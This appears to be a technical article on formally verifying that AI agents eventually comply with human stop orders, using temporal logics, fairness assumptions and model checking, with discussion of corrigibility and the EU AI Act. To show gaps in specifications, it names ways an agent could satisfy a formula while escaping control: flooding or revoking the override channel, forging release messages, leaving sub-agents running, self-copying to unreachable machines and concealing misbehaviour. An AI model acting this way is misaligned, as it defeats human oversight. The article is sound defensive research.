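# Verifying that AI systems eventually comply: formal methods for liveness properties

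## Safety, liveness and fairness: what the terms mean

Formal verification means proving, by mathematical argument or exhaustive calculation, that a system behaves as its specification requires. In 1967 Robert Floyd published a method for proving that a program never finishes with a wrong answer and that it does finish. A few years later, Leslie Lamport started writing algorithms for several cooperating processes. Few such algorithms are meant to finish, so he had to generalise both claims. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) describes safety as what a program may do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

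Both kinds of claim come up when a person supervises an AI agent, meaning a program in which a trained model chooses actions such as searching files or running commands. "The agent never deletes the backups" is a safety claim, and a single log entry can refute it. "If a person orders the agent to stop, it eventually stops" is a liveness claim. If the agent has ignored the order for an hour, it may still stop in the next minute, so no log, however long, proves the claim false. A log showing that the agent promptly obeyed every order to stop doesn't prove the claim true either, since the agent may never obey the next one.

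### Transition systems and traces

Proofs here are usually about a transition system, which consists of a set of states, one of which is the starting state, and the moves between them. Li, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Verify LTL with Fairness Assumptions Efficiently*, use a standard form in which every state has at least one successor and is labelled with the set of basic statements that are true there. A trace is the infinite sequence of states that one run of the system passes through. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, make a halting run infinite by repeating its final state forever. A property is a set of traces, and a system has the property if all of its traces belong to that set.

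The example throughout is a simple agent that works on a task until a person sends an override, which is a command to stop, yield or change course. The agent can act on the override only between tool calls.

| State | What it stands for | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| W | working, no override pending | *request* to P, or stay in W |
| P | override pending, between tool calls | *call* to T, or *yield* to S |
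| T | override pending, tool call running | *return* to P, or stay in T |
| S | stopped for good | none (the trace repeats S) |

The agent starts in W. The proposition o means "an override is pending" and is true in P and T, while c means "the agent has complied" and is true only in S.

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a notation for statements about single traces. Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into computer science in 1977. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

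- G p: p holds now and at every later moment.
- F p: p holds now or at some later moment.
- X p: p holds at the next moment.
- p U q: q holds now or at some later moment, and p holds at every moment before that.

On the trace W, P, T, P, S, S, …, the formula F c is true because the agent reaches S, where c holds. X o is true because the second state is P, where o holds. G o is false because o doesn't hold at W. The operators can also be combined. GF p means that p holds infinitely often, and FG p means that from some point on, p always holds.

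Eventual compliance then becomes the response property G(o → F c), which means that whenever an override is pending (o), the system complies (c) at that moment or later. Other formulas for deference have different consequences, but this is the simplest one that presents the difficulty.

### What a finite prefix can settle

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) informally distinguished safety, meaning that something will not happen, from liveness, meaning that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider made liveness precise eight years later, with definitions based on what can be determined from a prefix, a finite beginning of a trace.

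A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite prefix that no continuation can make satisfy the property. In symbols, if σ is not in the property, then σ has a finite prefix α such that αβ is not in the property for any continuation β. Mutual exclusion is the standard example, because once two processes have been in their critical sections at the same time, nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

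A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence α of states has some continuation β such that αβ is in the property. In other words, whatever has happened so far, the required event can still occur. Termination is the simplest example.

The response property passes this test because any finite sequence of states, even one with a thousand ignored overrides, can be extended by repeating S forever. Every earlier override then has compliance after it, so the trace satisfies G(o → F c). The response property is not a safety property. The trace W, P, T, P, T, … violates it because the override stays pending and S never comes, but every finite prefix of that trace could still be extended to reach S.

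Alpern and Schneider considered a stricter definition, called "absolute liveness", but rejected it because it excludes response properties such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Under absolute liveness, a trace that satisfies a property must still satisfy it after any finite sequence is added to the front. A trace with no overrides trivially satisfies the response property, but adding a single unanswered override to the front violates it. They argued that response properties intuitively count as liveness, and their broader definition has remained in use.

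Adding a deadline turns response into a safety property. Bounded response with a limit of three steps is written G(o → (c ∨ X c ∨ XX c ∨ XXX c)), which requires compliance at once or within three steps. The prefix W, P, T, P, T already violates this, whatever follows, because the override was pending at the second state and c is absent from that state and the next three. The same reasoning works for any fixed limit k. The form of the formula also shows that bounded response is a safety property. *A First-Order Logic Characterization of Safety and Co-Safety Languages* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2022) defines a fragment of LTL in which negation stands only in front of basic statements and the only temporal operators are "next" and "release" (the dual of "until", with G as a special case). Formulas in that fragment express only safety properties, and the bounded response formula belongs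 to it.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, "The agent starts no new tool call until it stops, and it does stop" has the form p U q. A prefix can refute the part about tool calls, but not the part about stopping. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the construction can be given without it.

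Any property P is the intersection of a safety property C and a liveness property L. Let C be the set of traces all of whose prefixes can be continued to a trace in P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L consist of P together with every trace outside C. A trace in both C and L must be in P, so their intersection is P. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence α has a continuation in L. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, then no continuation of α is in C, so all of them are in L.

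The theorem matters in practice because the safety and liveness parts call for different proofs. A safety proof typically relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every move preserves. Proving liveness requires what Alpern and Schneider call a well-foundedness argument, which typically means finding a quantity that cannot decrease forever and showing that it keeps decreasing until the required event happens. The only property that belongs to both classes is the trivial one that contains every trace.

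### Why a model needs fairness

A transition system specifies which steps may happen, but not which must. Lamport encountered this problem in the 1977 paper, in a program with a producer that puts messages into a buffer and a consumer that takes them out. Either process can take each step, so in some runs the producer takes every step. It fills the buffer and then checks for space forever, while the consumer never gets a turn. Such a run is safe because the buffer never overflows, but it violates liveness. Lamport therefore counted an execution as legitimate only if every process that has not halted takes infinitely many steps.

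Fairness assumptions refine the basic assumption that something keeps moving. They rule out traces in which the scheduler, meaning whatever decides which move comes next, withholds some move forever. The basic assumption is too weak for systems with several components because, as *Enabling Preserving Bisimulation Equivalence* (2021) points out, a system of independent components makes progress as long as one of them does.

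The two standard assumptions depend on when a move is enabled, that is, possible from the current state. In the notation of Lamport (2000), in *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, carried over to the letters used here, they are:

- Weak fairness for a move A: FG enabled(A) → GF A. If A is at some point enabled for good, then A happens infinitely often.
- Strong fairness for a move A: GF enabled(A) → GF A. If A is enabled infinitely often, even with interruptions, then A happens infinitely often.

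Any trace that satisfies the strong condition satisfies the weak one too, because being enabled for good implies being enabled infinitely often.

Weak fairness for *yield* does not rule out the endless run W, P, T, P, T, …. *Yield* is enabled in P but disabled in T, so each tool call interrupts it and it is never enabled for good. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) lists several equivalent definitions of weak fairness. Under one of them, a trace is weakly fair to a move if it contains infinitely many of those moves or infinitely many states in which the move is disabled. This run contains infinitely many T's, so it is weakly fair to *yield*. Weak fairness for *yield* excludes no runs in this model, because the agent cannot stay in P.

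Strong fairness does exclude the run. The agent is in P infinitely often, so *yield* is enabled infinitely often, and it never happens.

The agent can also fail to stop because a tool call hangs, which gives W, P, T, T, T, … Weak fairness for *return* rules out this run, because *return* is continuously enabled while the agent stays in T. Strong fairness for *yield* is not enough, since *yield* was enabled only once.

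| Trace | Response property | Weak fairness for *yield* | Strong fairness for *yield* | Weak fairness for *return* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, P, S, S, … | holds | allows it | allows it | allows it |
| W, P, T, P, T, … | fails | allows it | excludes it | allows it |
| W, P, T, T, T, … | fails | allows it | allows it | excludes it |

Strong fairness for *yield* and weak fairness for *return* are enough to prove the response property. Suppose an override is pending and the agent never reaches S. Then it is always in P or T from then on. If it visits P infinitely often, strong fairness for *yield* takes it to S, a contradiction. If it visits P only finitely often, it eventually stays in T forever, but weak fairness for *return* takes it out of T, also a contradiction.

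The proof does not limit how long the agent takes to yield. The agent can make any finite number of tool calls after the override before yielding and still satisfy fairness, so bounded response fails for every k, with or without the fairness assumption.

### What a fairness assumption commits one to

The agent has the response property only if its runs are fair. Li and colleagues write this as φ_f → φ, where φ_f is the fairness assumption and φ is the property. Proving this formula establishes φ for the real system only if φ_f is true of that system.

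There is a formal test for φ_f, but it is weak. Lamport calls a condition a fairness property for a system if every finite run of the system can be extended to an infinite run that meets the condition. He reports a proof that weak and strong fairness always pass this test when they apply to moves the system actually has. But in the four-state model the response property also passes, since the agent can always get to S from P or T. The test therefore does not prevent someone from assuming the property they want to prove.

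In *Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions*, Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper use this to their advantage. They define a system as satisfying a property "within fairness" when every finite run can be extended to one with the property. Their example is a server that can reject requests forever while its resource is locked. It satisfies "results come infinitely often" within fairness, because the resource could always become free. In a faulty variant, a locked resource can never become free again, so no fairness assumption can make the property hold. The check can therefore find real errors, such as an agent whose designer left out *yield*. However, passing the check shows only that some fair implementation would comply, not that this one does.

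Specialists disagree about how freely to assume fairness. Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper hold that a liveness proof almost always needs some fairness hypothesis to rule out extreme runs that no reasonable implementation would produce. *Enabling Preserving Bisimulation Equivalence* gives a counterexample in which Alice chooses each day between two breakfasts, one of them with jam. As a vegetarian, she may pick jam every time, but weak and strong fairness both require her to have the other breakfast eventually. *Structure Preserving Bisimilarity, Supporting an Operational Petri Net Semantics of CCSP* (2015) leaves out both assumptions because "the real world is largely unfair". It also distinguishes local assumptions, about particular choices, from global ones, about all choices of a type. The agent example clearly needs local assumptions. The move *request* is enabled for as long as the agent works,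 so applying weak fairness to every move would require the human to send an override eventually.

The breakfast objection applies to the agent. Weak fairness for *return* is an assumption about tools, and an engineer can make it true with a timeout. Strong fairness for *yield* is an assumption about what the agent chooses in P, so it already contains most of what the operators wanted to know. If training has produced a policy that always makes one more tool call, the assumption is false and the proof, though valid, doesn't apply to that agent.

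A design change can shift part of that burden. Suppose *yield* is also possible in T, so that the agent can abandon a running tool call. *Yield* is then continuously enabled from the override onwards, and weak fairness for *yield* is enough to exclude both bad runs. This fairness condition is still an assumption about the agent unless a separate supervising process performs *yield*. In that case it is an assumption about an ordinary scheduler, which engineers have much better ways to check.

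## Writing eventual deference to a human override as a formula

The response property G(o → F c) is the shortest formula for eventual deference, but an agent can satisfy it in ways no operator would accept. Other formulas rule out some of these behaviors but allow different unacceptable ones. The four-state agent is simple enough to test these formulas on.

### Response and bounded response

Suppose an agent never reads overrides but restarts every night for maintenance, and counts as stopped (c) while it restarts. The agent still stops at some point after each override (o), so G(o → F c) is true. The formula requires a stop to follow each override but doesn't require the override to cause it.

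One occurrence of c can also satisfy the formula for any number of overrides. If an operator orders the agent to change course and later orders it to stop, a single pause is enough for both orders, unless the specification gives each kind of order its own pair of propositions. The formula also allows the agent to finish its task before it stops, or to start work again a moment later.

Bounded response, G(o → F≤k c), where F≤k means "now or within k steps", excludes the long delay but not the early restart. It also requires the agent to stop by step k even in the middle of an operation that is dangerous to abandon. An agent that halts within k steps satisfies the formula even if it has debited one account and not yet credited the other. The usual fix is to define c as "stopped in a safe state" and make k large enough for the agent to reach one.

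### Compliance until release

To keep a stopped agent stopped, the specification needs a proposition r for "the human has released the agent" and a weaker form of "until". The formula p W q means that p holds until q does, or forever if q never comes. Lasting compliance is then

G(o → F c) ∧ G(c → (c W r)).

The ordinary until operator would be wrong here because it requires r to become true at some point. If a human shut an agent down for good and never released it, the specification would be false.

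The second half is a safety property, because one moment of work without a release violates it. Engineers can prove it with an invariant, without changing the liveness argument for the first half. An agent that pauses on its own must also wait for a release, unless c covers only the pauses that follow an override.

An agent can satisfy both halves by stopping while a sub-agent it started keeps running, because c describes only the agent's own process. It can also forge the release if r only records a message in a channel the agent can write to.

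### Whether the agent can stop, and whether the human can make it stop

Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the branching futures of a state as well as single traces. In AG EF c, AG means "in every reachable state" and EF c means "some path leads to c", so the formula means that stopping always remains possible. The four-state model satisfies it with no fairness assumption, because *yield* leads from P to S and every other working state has a route to P. But an agent that has *yield* available and picks another tool call every time also satisfies the formula. Like the "within fairness" check of Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper, it establishes only that a path to stopping exists.

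AG EF c isn't a property of traces, so it may not survive the removal of transitions from a model. If we delete *yield*, every remaining trace was already a trace of the original system, so any trace property of the original still holds. But AG EF c fails, because S can no longer be reached. Training can have the same effect, since a policy that always picks the same move in a given state removes the other branches. A proof of AG EF c for the software around a trained model may therefore no longer apply once the policy is in place. A proof of the response property still applies, provided it didn't rely on a fairness assumption about the agent's choices.

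Alternating-time temporal logic, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed in the 1990s, also represents who controls which moves. The formula ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F c means that the human has a strategy (a rule for choosing moves) that leads to c whatever everyone else does. In the four-state model the human controls only *request*. The agent can answer it with endless tool calls, so the formula is false in W. It becomes true if the human gets a second move, *kill*, that leads from P and T straight to S and takes priority over the agent's moves.

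Without AG in front, ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F c only requires that the human have a strategy at the start. Consider an agent that a human can stop during its first minute, but that then copies itself to machines the human can't reach. The formula is true at the start because the human could stop the agent immediately. AG⟨⟨human⟩⟩F c is false for this agent because it requires the human to have a strategy in every reachable state. But even this stronger formula only requires that the human could stop the agent, not that the human will. The standard semantics assumes that the human sees the whole state and can react at every step. If an agent conceals its misbehaviour, the strategy still exists, but the human has no reason to use it.

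The table below shows whether each formula holds in the current four-state model, which does not include *kill*. The last column assumes strong fairness for *yield*, weak fairness for *return*, and that the human controls *request*.

| Formula | Meaning | No fairness | With fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(o → F c) | every override leads to compliance | fails | holds |
| G(o → F≤k c) | the same, within k steps | fails | fails |
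| G(o → F c) ∧ G(c → (c W r)) | compliance comes and lasts until release | fails | holds |
| AG EF c | stopping always remains possible | holds | holds |
| AG⟨⟨human⟩⟩F c | the human can always force a stop | fails | holds |

### Overrides that never arrive

If we delete *request* instead of *yield*, the agent works in W forever, o is never true, and G(o → F c) holds because there is no override to respond to. This is vacuous satisfaction, which *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) gives as an example of how a specification can be too weak. A real agent could prevent overrides by revoking the operator's credentials, flooding the queue that carries overrides, or persuading the operator that all is well. Bounded response and lasting compliance don't help, since both also hold for an agent that never receives an override and never stops.

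It would be a mistake to add GF o, "overrides keep coming", because that obliges the human to send them. The specification needs a separate requirement that the channel stays usable, such as

AG⟨⟨human⟩⟩X(o ∨ c).

In every reachable state, the human can ensure that at the next moment an override is pending or the agent has stopped. The original four-state model satisfies this condition if the human controls *request*, but the model without *request* fails it in state W.

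Engineers who prefer to keep using trace properties can represent the button press and the pending override separately. Let b mean "a person presses the button", and keep o for "an override is pending". Then G(b → F o) means that every press eventually registers, and together with the response property G(o → F c) it implies G(b → F c). But an agent that keeps people away from the button satisfies G(b → F o) vacuously. Some gap of this kind always remains, so b should be an event over which the agent has as little influence as possible.

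### Meeting a specification by breaking its assumptions

This problem is well known in reactive synthesis, where software constructs a controller from a specification. The specification usually has the form A → G, meaning that if the environment meets the assumptions A, the system meets the guarantees G. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a coach who promises to win a match if none of his players gets injured. He can keep this promise even without winning, by injuring one of his own players in the last few minutes.

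Synthesis tools regularly produce controllers of the second sort. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give the example of a robot in a maze of six cells, three across and two down. It must keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners, and the only way between the rows is through the two middle cells. A second robot moves in the same maze. The designer assumes that it keeps returning to the other two corners, so it always clears the passage eventually. Majumdar and colleagues gave this problem to the synthesis tool slugs, which produced a strategy where the first robot waits until the second has moved to the upper row, then drives into the lower left corner and stays there permanently. If the second robot doesn't set off at once, the first parks in the passage instead. In both cases the second robot can no longer keep returning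 to both its corners, so the assumption is false and the first robot satisfies the specification without returning to its own corners.

An example from Bloem and colleagues applies to overrides with almost no change to its formulas, if o marks the moment the operator gives an order. The guarantee is G(o → F c). The assumption is that the operator keeps giving orders, GF o, and never repeats one before the agent has complied with it, G(o → X(¬o W c)). If the agent never complies with the first order, the second condition requires the operator to stay silent from then on, which violates the first. The specification requires the guarantee only when the assumption holds, so an agent that never complies still satisfies it.

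Chatterjee and colleagues describe a related mistake that a designer can make. Their system must eventually grant every request, but may not grant one in the step after a *cancel* signal. No system can guarantee this, because the environment might send *cancel* at every step. Assuming that *cancel* never comes would make the specification achievable, but a system built on that assumption would ignore the signal. A better assumption is that after each request, *cancel* is absent at some later step. For an AI agent, the equivalent mistake would be to make the task specification achievable by assuming that nobody interrupts.

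The fairness proofs in the previous section have the same form. They establish φ_f → φ, where φ_f includes the assumption that tool calls return. If an agent starts a process that never ends, φ_f is false, and the implication holds no matter how the agent treats the override.

Majumdar and colleagues propose an extra condition called non-conflictingness, which requires that after every finite stretch of play, the environment can still meet its liveness assumptions. For a single assumption this is AG EF F_A, where F_A marks the states that the environment must keep visiting. Like AG EF c, the condition concerns branches and cannot be expressed by rewriting A and G, so Majumdar and colleagues changed the algorithm instead. They work with GR(1), a restricted class of specifications in which assumptions and guarantees combine safety conditions with conditions of the form "infinitely often". Like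 the standard algorithm, theirs takes time quadratic in the number of states. The assumption-guarantee format is still in use, for instance in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026).

Bloem and colleagues discuss a stricter test, in which the environment must be able to meet its assumptions whatever the system does. An engineer can run it by swapping the two roles and checking whether the environment has a strategy for meeting them. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong, but that strength seems right for an override channel, because a person's ability to give an order shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

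### What corrigibility adds

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates this definition as four conditions. The table matches these conditions with formulas, where d means "the stop channel is broken", u means "it works again", and c₁ to cₙ mean that the agent and each of its sub-agents have stopped.

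| Condition | Closest formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate or assist attempts to alter or switch off the system | G(o → F c) ∧ G(c → (c W r)) | active assistance |
| Do not manipulate or deceive the programmers | none over these states | the whole condition |
| Tend to repair safety measures that break | G(d → F u) | damage that nobody detects |
| Preserve the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system as it evolves | AG⟨⟨human⟩⟩F(c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₙ) | sub-agents missing from the model |

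The second row has no formula because the states don't record what the programmers believe or why the agent sends a message. If the states had a label for "the agent has made a false statement", a designer could at least write a safety property that forbids such statements, though it wouldn't rule out manipulation with true ones.

A temporal-logic formula can forbid an agent to disable its shutdown button, but it can't express whether the agent has an incentive to do so. That depends on the agent's preferences, which the transition system doesn't contain. For example, two agents might run in a sandbox where neither can touch the button, and only one would disable it if it could. Both have the same traces and the same branching futures, so no LTL, CTL or alternating-time formula over this model can tell them apart. Proofs about shutdown incentives therefore start from a model of the agent's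 preferences. Soares and colleagues looked for utility functions that make an agent shut down when someone presses the button, without giving it an incentive to prevent or cause the press.

Thorstad also cites a shorter list by the philosopher Elliott Thornley: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A formal specification of deference also needs to be paired with a requirement like the last one, because a machine that starts in S and never leaves it satisfies every formula in the catalogue without doing any useful work.

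Thorstad's own version changes the list in three ways. He replaces the button with a shutdown request, which may come by any route. He drops the ban on causing such requests, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage a request. He also limits the duty to stated circumstances C, because different circumstances may call for different shutdown behaviour. As a formula, this is G((o ∧ C) → F c). If the agent itself judges whether C holds, it can escape the duty by judging that C doesn't hold, which again satisfies the formula vacuously.

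### Thirty properties for LLM agents

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, by Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), is the most detailed attempt to write such formulas for agents built on large language models. They model a host agent that takes a user's request, splits it into sub-tasks and hands these to tools or other agents. A second model follows a single sub-task through eleven states, from CREATED through READY, DISPATCHING and IN PROGRESS to COMPLETED, ERROR or CANCELED. The April 2026 version has 16 properties for the host agent (HP1 to HP16) and 14 for the sub-task (TL1 to TL14).

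TL1 is the main liveness property of the second group:

AG(state = CREATED → AF(state ∈ {COMPLETED, ERROR, CANCELED})).

AF means "eventually, on every path". A system that ignores every request to cancel satisfies TL1, as long as its sub-tasks run to completion or end in an error. None of the 14 formulas has a proposition for the user's request to cancel, so none can require that the request takes effect. TL11 makes cancellation permanent, as G(c → (c W r)) does when no release exists. TL3, TL12 and TL13 list CANCELED among the states that may come next.

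In some states the formulas even forbid obeying a cancellation immediately. Under TL2, a sub-task in READY that needs an external tool or agent must eventually reach DISPATCHING. If the user cancels such a sub-task in READY and the system obeys immediately, TL11 requires the sub-task to stay in CANCELED forever. It then never reaches DISPATCHING, which violates TL2. Obeying a cancellation immediately in DISPATCHING likewise violates TL4, under which a sub-task in that state must eventually reach IN PROGRESS.

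Allegrini and colleagues illustrate their framework with a financial planner that invests $1,000 through a bank's interface. If the user cancels the investment while that sub-task is in READY, the system can satisfy all 14 properties only by starting the transaction first. This can't be the intention, since they write that a user may cancel a sub-task at various points in its lifecycle. The repair is short. TL2 and TL4 need CANCELED as an alternative outcome, which TL3 already has, and the list needs a new property. With x for "the user has asked to cancel", it could be

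AG((x ∧ state ∈ {CREATED, AWAITING DEPENDENCY, READY}) → AF(state = CANCELED)).

It stops short of IN PROGRESS because an external call may finish before the cancellation reaches it.

The host-agent list contains another mistake in HP15, whose wording requires that a reply from the host agent be "always possible". The formula is EF(Resp_H), which means that some path from the start leads to a reply. A host agent that answers one prompt and then freezes satisfies it. "Always possible" would be AG EF(Resp_H). The revision corrected other formulas, including HP12, where "in some next state" became "eventually, on every path", but it kept EF here. This has limited effect because HP1 requires a response to every prompt.

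HP13 and HP14 require other agents and tools to answer every call. The host agent can't make them answer, so these two properties are assumptions about the environment, and HP1 may well depend on them.

Allegrini and colleagues do not report model-checking any of the 30 properties. In their case study, they argue informally that the properties would constrain an attacker at four points in the architecture. They leave deriving models from code and checking them to future work. A model checker would probably have exposed the conflict between TL2 and TL11 if given a model with a cancel move in READY.

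### Whether "eventually" is good enough

An agent that obeys a stop order after a thousand years satisfies the response property. Critics of unbounded liveness conclude that the property is too weak to be worth proving. They can also point out that nobody can use a log to show that an agent violated it.

One reason to leave the number out is that a step in a model has no fixed length. On the trace W, P, T, P, S, … the agent complies three steps after the override. If an engineer refines the model so that the tool call takes three states, the same run becomes W, P, T, T, T, P, S, … and compliance takes five steps. Bounded response with k = 3 is true of the first trace but false of the second, though the agent hasn't changed. G(o → F c) is true of both. A proof of the unbounded formula still holds if the tool is slower or the machine is different, whereas a bound is often a guess. Harmless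 network delays violate the specification if the bound is too short, and a bound that is too long rules out very little.

Checking a plan rather than a running system often imposes a deadline that the checker didn't choose. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and evaluates formulas on the finite trace it produces. On such a trace, F c means that c holds at some point before the plan ends. So an override still unanswered at the last action counts as a violation, even if the agent would have stopped one step later.

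Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2009) observe in *From Liveness to Promptness* that designers who write "eventually" tend to mean "within some bound that I don't know yet". Their logic, prompt LTL, adds an operator F_p to express this. A system satisfies G(o → F_p c) if there is some number k such that, on all of its traces, compliance follows every override within k steps. The designer doesn't have to supply k.

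Prompt response differs from ordinary response in the order of the quantifiers. Response allows each override its own finite delay, while prompt response requires one bound k for all of them. If an agent resumes work after each release and makes one more tool call before complying than it did the time before, response holds because the agent complies with every override, but prompt response fails because the delays grow without limit. Prompt response also fails in the four-state model, even with fairness, for the same reason that every fixed bound does. So a strong fairness assumption about the agent's choices, already the most doubtful part of that proof, isn't enough for promptness.

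Kupferman and colleagues show that tools can check and synthesise prompt specifications with methods close to those for ordinary LTL. But prompt response still has the other problem critics raised, which is that no finite record can refute it. However long an agent has kept an operator waiting, the bound k might be larger.

Prompt response seems a sensible minimum for an override at the design stage, because it rules out an agent that gets slower without limit and it doesn't tie the proof to a particular machine. The operator of a running system also needs a limit in seconds, which is a matter for timeouts in operation. In some finite models, the liveness proof itself implies a bound, which leaves the two sides little to disagree about.

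### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, describes the override in a short phrase that leaves much open. The people who oversee a system that the Act classes as high-risk must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that allows the system to "come to a halt in a safe state". The duty isn't in force yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

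Let h mean "the system has halted in a safe state", and let b again mean that a person presses the button. The wording then has at least three readings:

- AG EF h: a halt always remains possible. This takes "allows" literally.
- AG⟨⟨human⟩⟩F h: the people in charge can always force a halt.
- G(b → F h): every press of the button leads to a halt.

If S counts as a safe state, the four-state agent passes under the first reading with no fairness assumption. Under the other two, it fails without fairness assumptions about its choices and its tools, although adding the *kill* move would be enough to make it pass under the second. Under the first reading, a button that the agent is free to ignore would comply, which defeats the purpose of the article. The second reading fits the text best, because the duty concerns what people can do, and the third is the natural requirement for the button itself.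 A careful provider would prove the second and third, and also that every press registers.

The phrase "in a safe state" excludes the agent that halts between the debit and the credit, and leaves the provider to define a safe state for each use. The stop-button clause contains no deadline for halting and no requirement for how long the system must stay halted.

Using a language model for the translation would be risky. On one benchmark in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of such translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. They give seven of their nine principal claims the lowest certainty rating, so the figures may change. But a wrong translation is hard to notice afterwards, because a model checker will check whichever formula it is given, whether EF or AG EF.

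## Exhaustive checking of finite-state models

A finite calculation can settle whether a model with finitely many states eventually complies, even though eventual compliance and fairness assumptions both concern infinite behaviour. An infinite trace through finitely many states has to keep returning to some of them. If any trace violates an LTL formula, then some violating trace consists of a finite path followed by a loop that repeats forever. A program can search the model for such loops because the model contains every possible move, whereas a log contains only what one run has done so far and so cannot refute eventual compliance.

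Adding fairness doesn't change this. *Decidability of Liveness on the TSO Memory Model* (2021) discusses five progress properties of concurrent programs, two of which assume a fair scheduler, and all five are decidable when the system has finitely many states. Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper proved that their "within fairness" check is PSPACE-complete, so it is also decidable, and its memory use grows only polynomially with the input, although its running time may grow exponentially. The pessimistic claim is more convincing for models with unbounded counters or queues, where a violating trace may never visit the same state twice.

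### From a formula to a loop

To find a trace that violates the formula, the standard method first negates it. The negation of G(o → F c) is F(o ∧ G ¬c), which means that at some moment an override is pending and the agent never complies from then on.

The next step is to build a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the negation. It needs only two states, *idle* and *waiting*, of which only *waiting* is accepting. The automaton starts in *idle* and reads the label of each state on the trace. It can stay in *idle* whatever it reads. When it reads a label that contains o but not c, it can also move to *waiting*, where it stays as long as c is absent. If c then appears, the automaton has no move and that run fails. An infinite trace can therefore keep the automaton in *waiting* only if some override on the trace is never answered.

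The model and the automaton then run together. Each state of their product pairs a model state with the state the automaton reaches after reading that model state's label. For the four-state agent, six of the eight possible pairs are reachable.

| Product state | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| (W, idle) | (W, idle), (P, idle), (P, waiting) |
| (P, idle) | (T, idle), (T, waiting), (S, idle) |
| (T, idle) | (T, idle), (T, waiting), (P, idle), (P, waiting) |
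| (S, idle) | (S, idle) |
| (P, waiting) | (T, waiting) |
| (T, waiting) | (T, waiting), (P, waiting) |

What remains is to find a reachable cycle that contains a marked state. One such cycle alternates between (P, waiting) and (T, waiting), and another stays in (T, waiting). Dropping the automaton's half of each pair gives two counterexamples:

- the path W, followed by the loop P, T, P, T, …
- the path W, P, followed by the loop T, T, T, …

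These are the two bad runs that a person had to think of in the discussion of fairness. The search finds them mechanically, and it would do the same in a model with a million states. Verification researchers call a run of this shape a lasso.

The search takes time proportional to the size of the product, which can be large. Li and colleagues note that the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and that checking is NP-complete even for formulas whose only temporal operator is F. Override formulas are short, so the size of the model is usually the greater problem. A model with 40 yes-or-no variables can have over a trillion states.

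### Fairness as a condition on loops

Both counterexamples are unfair, so the checker has to be set up to ignore them. One way is to add the fairness assumption φ_f to the formula, giving φ_f → φ, and build an automaton for the whole formula. This quickly takes a lot of computation. In an example from Li and colleagues, a semaphore protocol has five processes and one strong fairness assumption for each, and the automaton for the assumptions alone has more than 300 states and a million transitions.

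Keeping the small automaton and restricting the search to fair cycles usually takes less computation. Strong fairness is a Streett condition, which requires that a run visiting the set of states A infinitely often also visits the set B infinitely often. For *yield*, A contains only P, the state where *yield* is possible, and B contains only S, which the agent can enter only by yielding. Weak fairness for *return* is also a Streett condition. It rules out staying in T forever, so A contains every state and B contains every state except T.

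The search works on strongly connected components, which are sets of states where each state can reach every other. If a component contains a state from A but none from B, a fair cycle inside it can't go through A, so the search deletes the A states and splits the rest into components again. It repeats this for every condition until nothing changes. If a component with a cycle and a marked state remains, a loop through all of its states is a fair counterexample. If none remains, the property holds under the assumptions.

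In the agent's product, the only component with marked states consists of (P, waiting) and (T, waiting). It contains P but not S, so the condition for *yield* deletes (P, waiting). The condition for *return* then deletes (T, waiting) and its loop. No states in the component remain, which confirms the earlier hand proof that the response property holds under the two assumptions.

Li and colleagues go further and rewrite the fairness formula as a list of alternatives before the search. Each alternative requires a statement to hold permanently from some point on and others to hold infinitely often, and the checker can test it directly on the components. This was up to four orders of magnitude faster on some examples. But the rewriting can make a formula exponentially longer, and on some inputs their method was much slower than the standard one.

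### Turning the liveness check into a safety check

Many verification tools are built for safety properties. In 2002 Armin Biere, Cyrille Artho and Viktor Schuppan published a way to use these tools for liveness by changing the model so that a loop that violates the liveness property becomes a reachable bad state.

The changed model has a second copy of the state variables. At any moment when an override is pending, it may store the current state in that copy, once per run. From then on it keeps a few one-bit records: whether c has occurred since the save, and for each Streett condition whether the run has visited A and whether it has visited B. A state of the changed model is bad if

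- the current state equals the stored one,
- c has not occurred since the save, and
- for every Streett condition, the run has either avoided A or visited B since the save.

A bad state means that the run has gone round a fair loop without complying, and it could repeat that loop forever. If no bad state is reachable, there is no such loop, and the response property holds. (If o marks only the moment when a person gives the order, the model needs one more bit to remember that the order is unanswered.)

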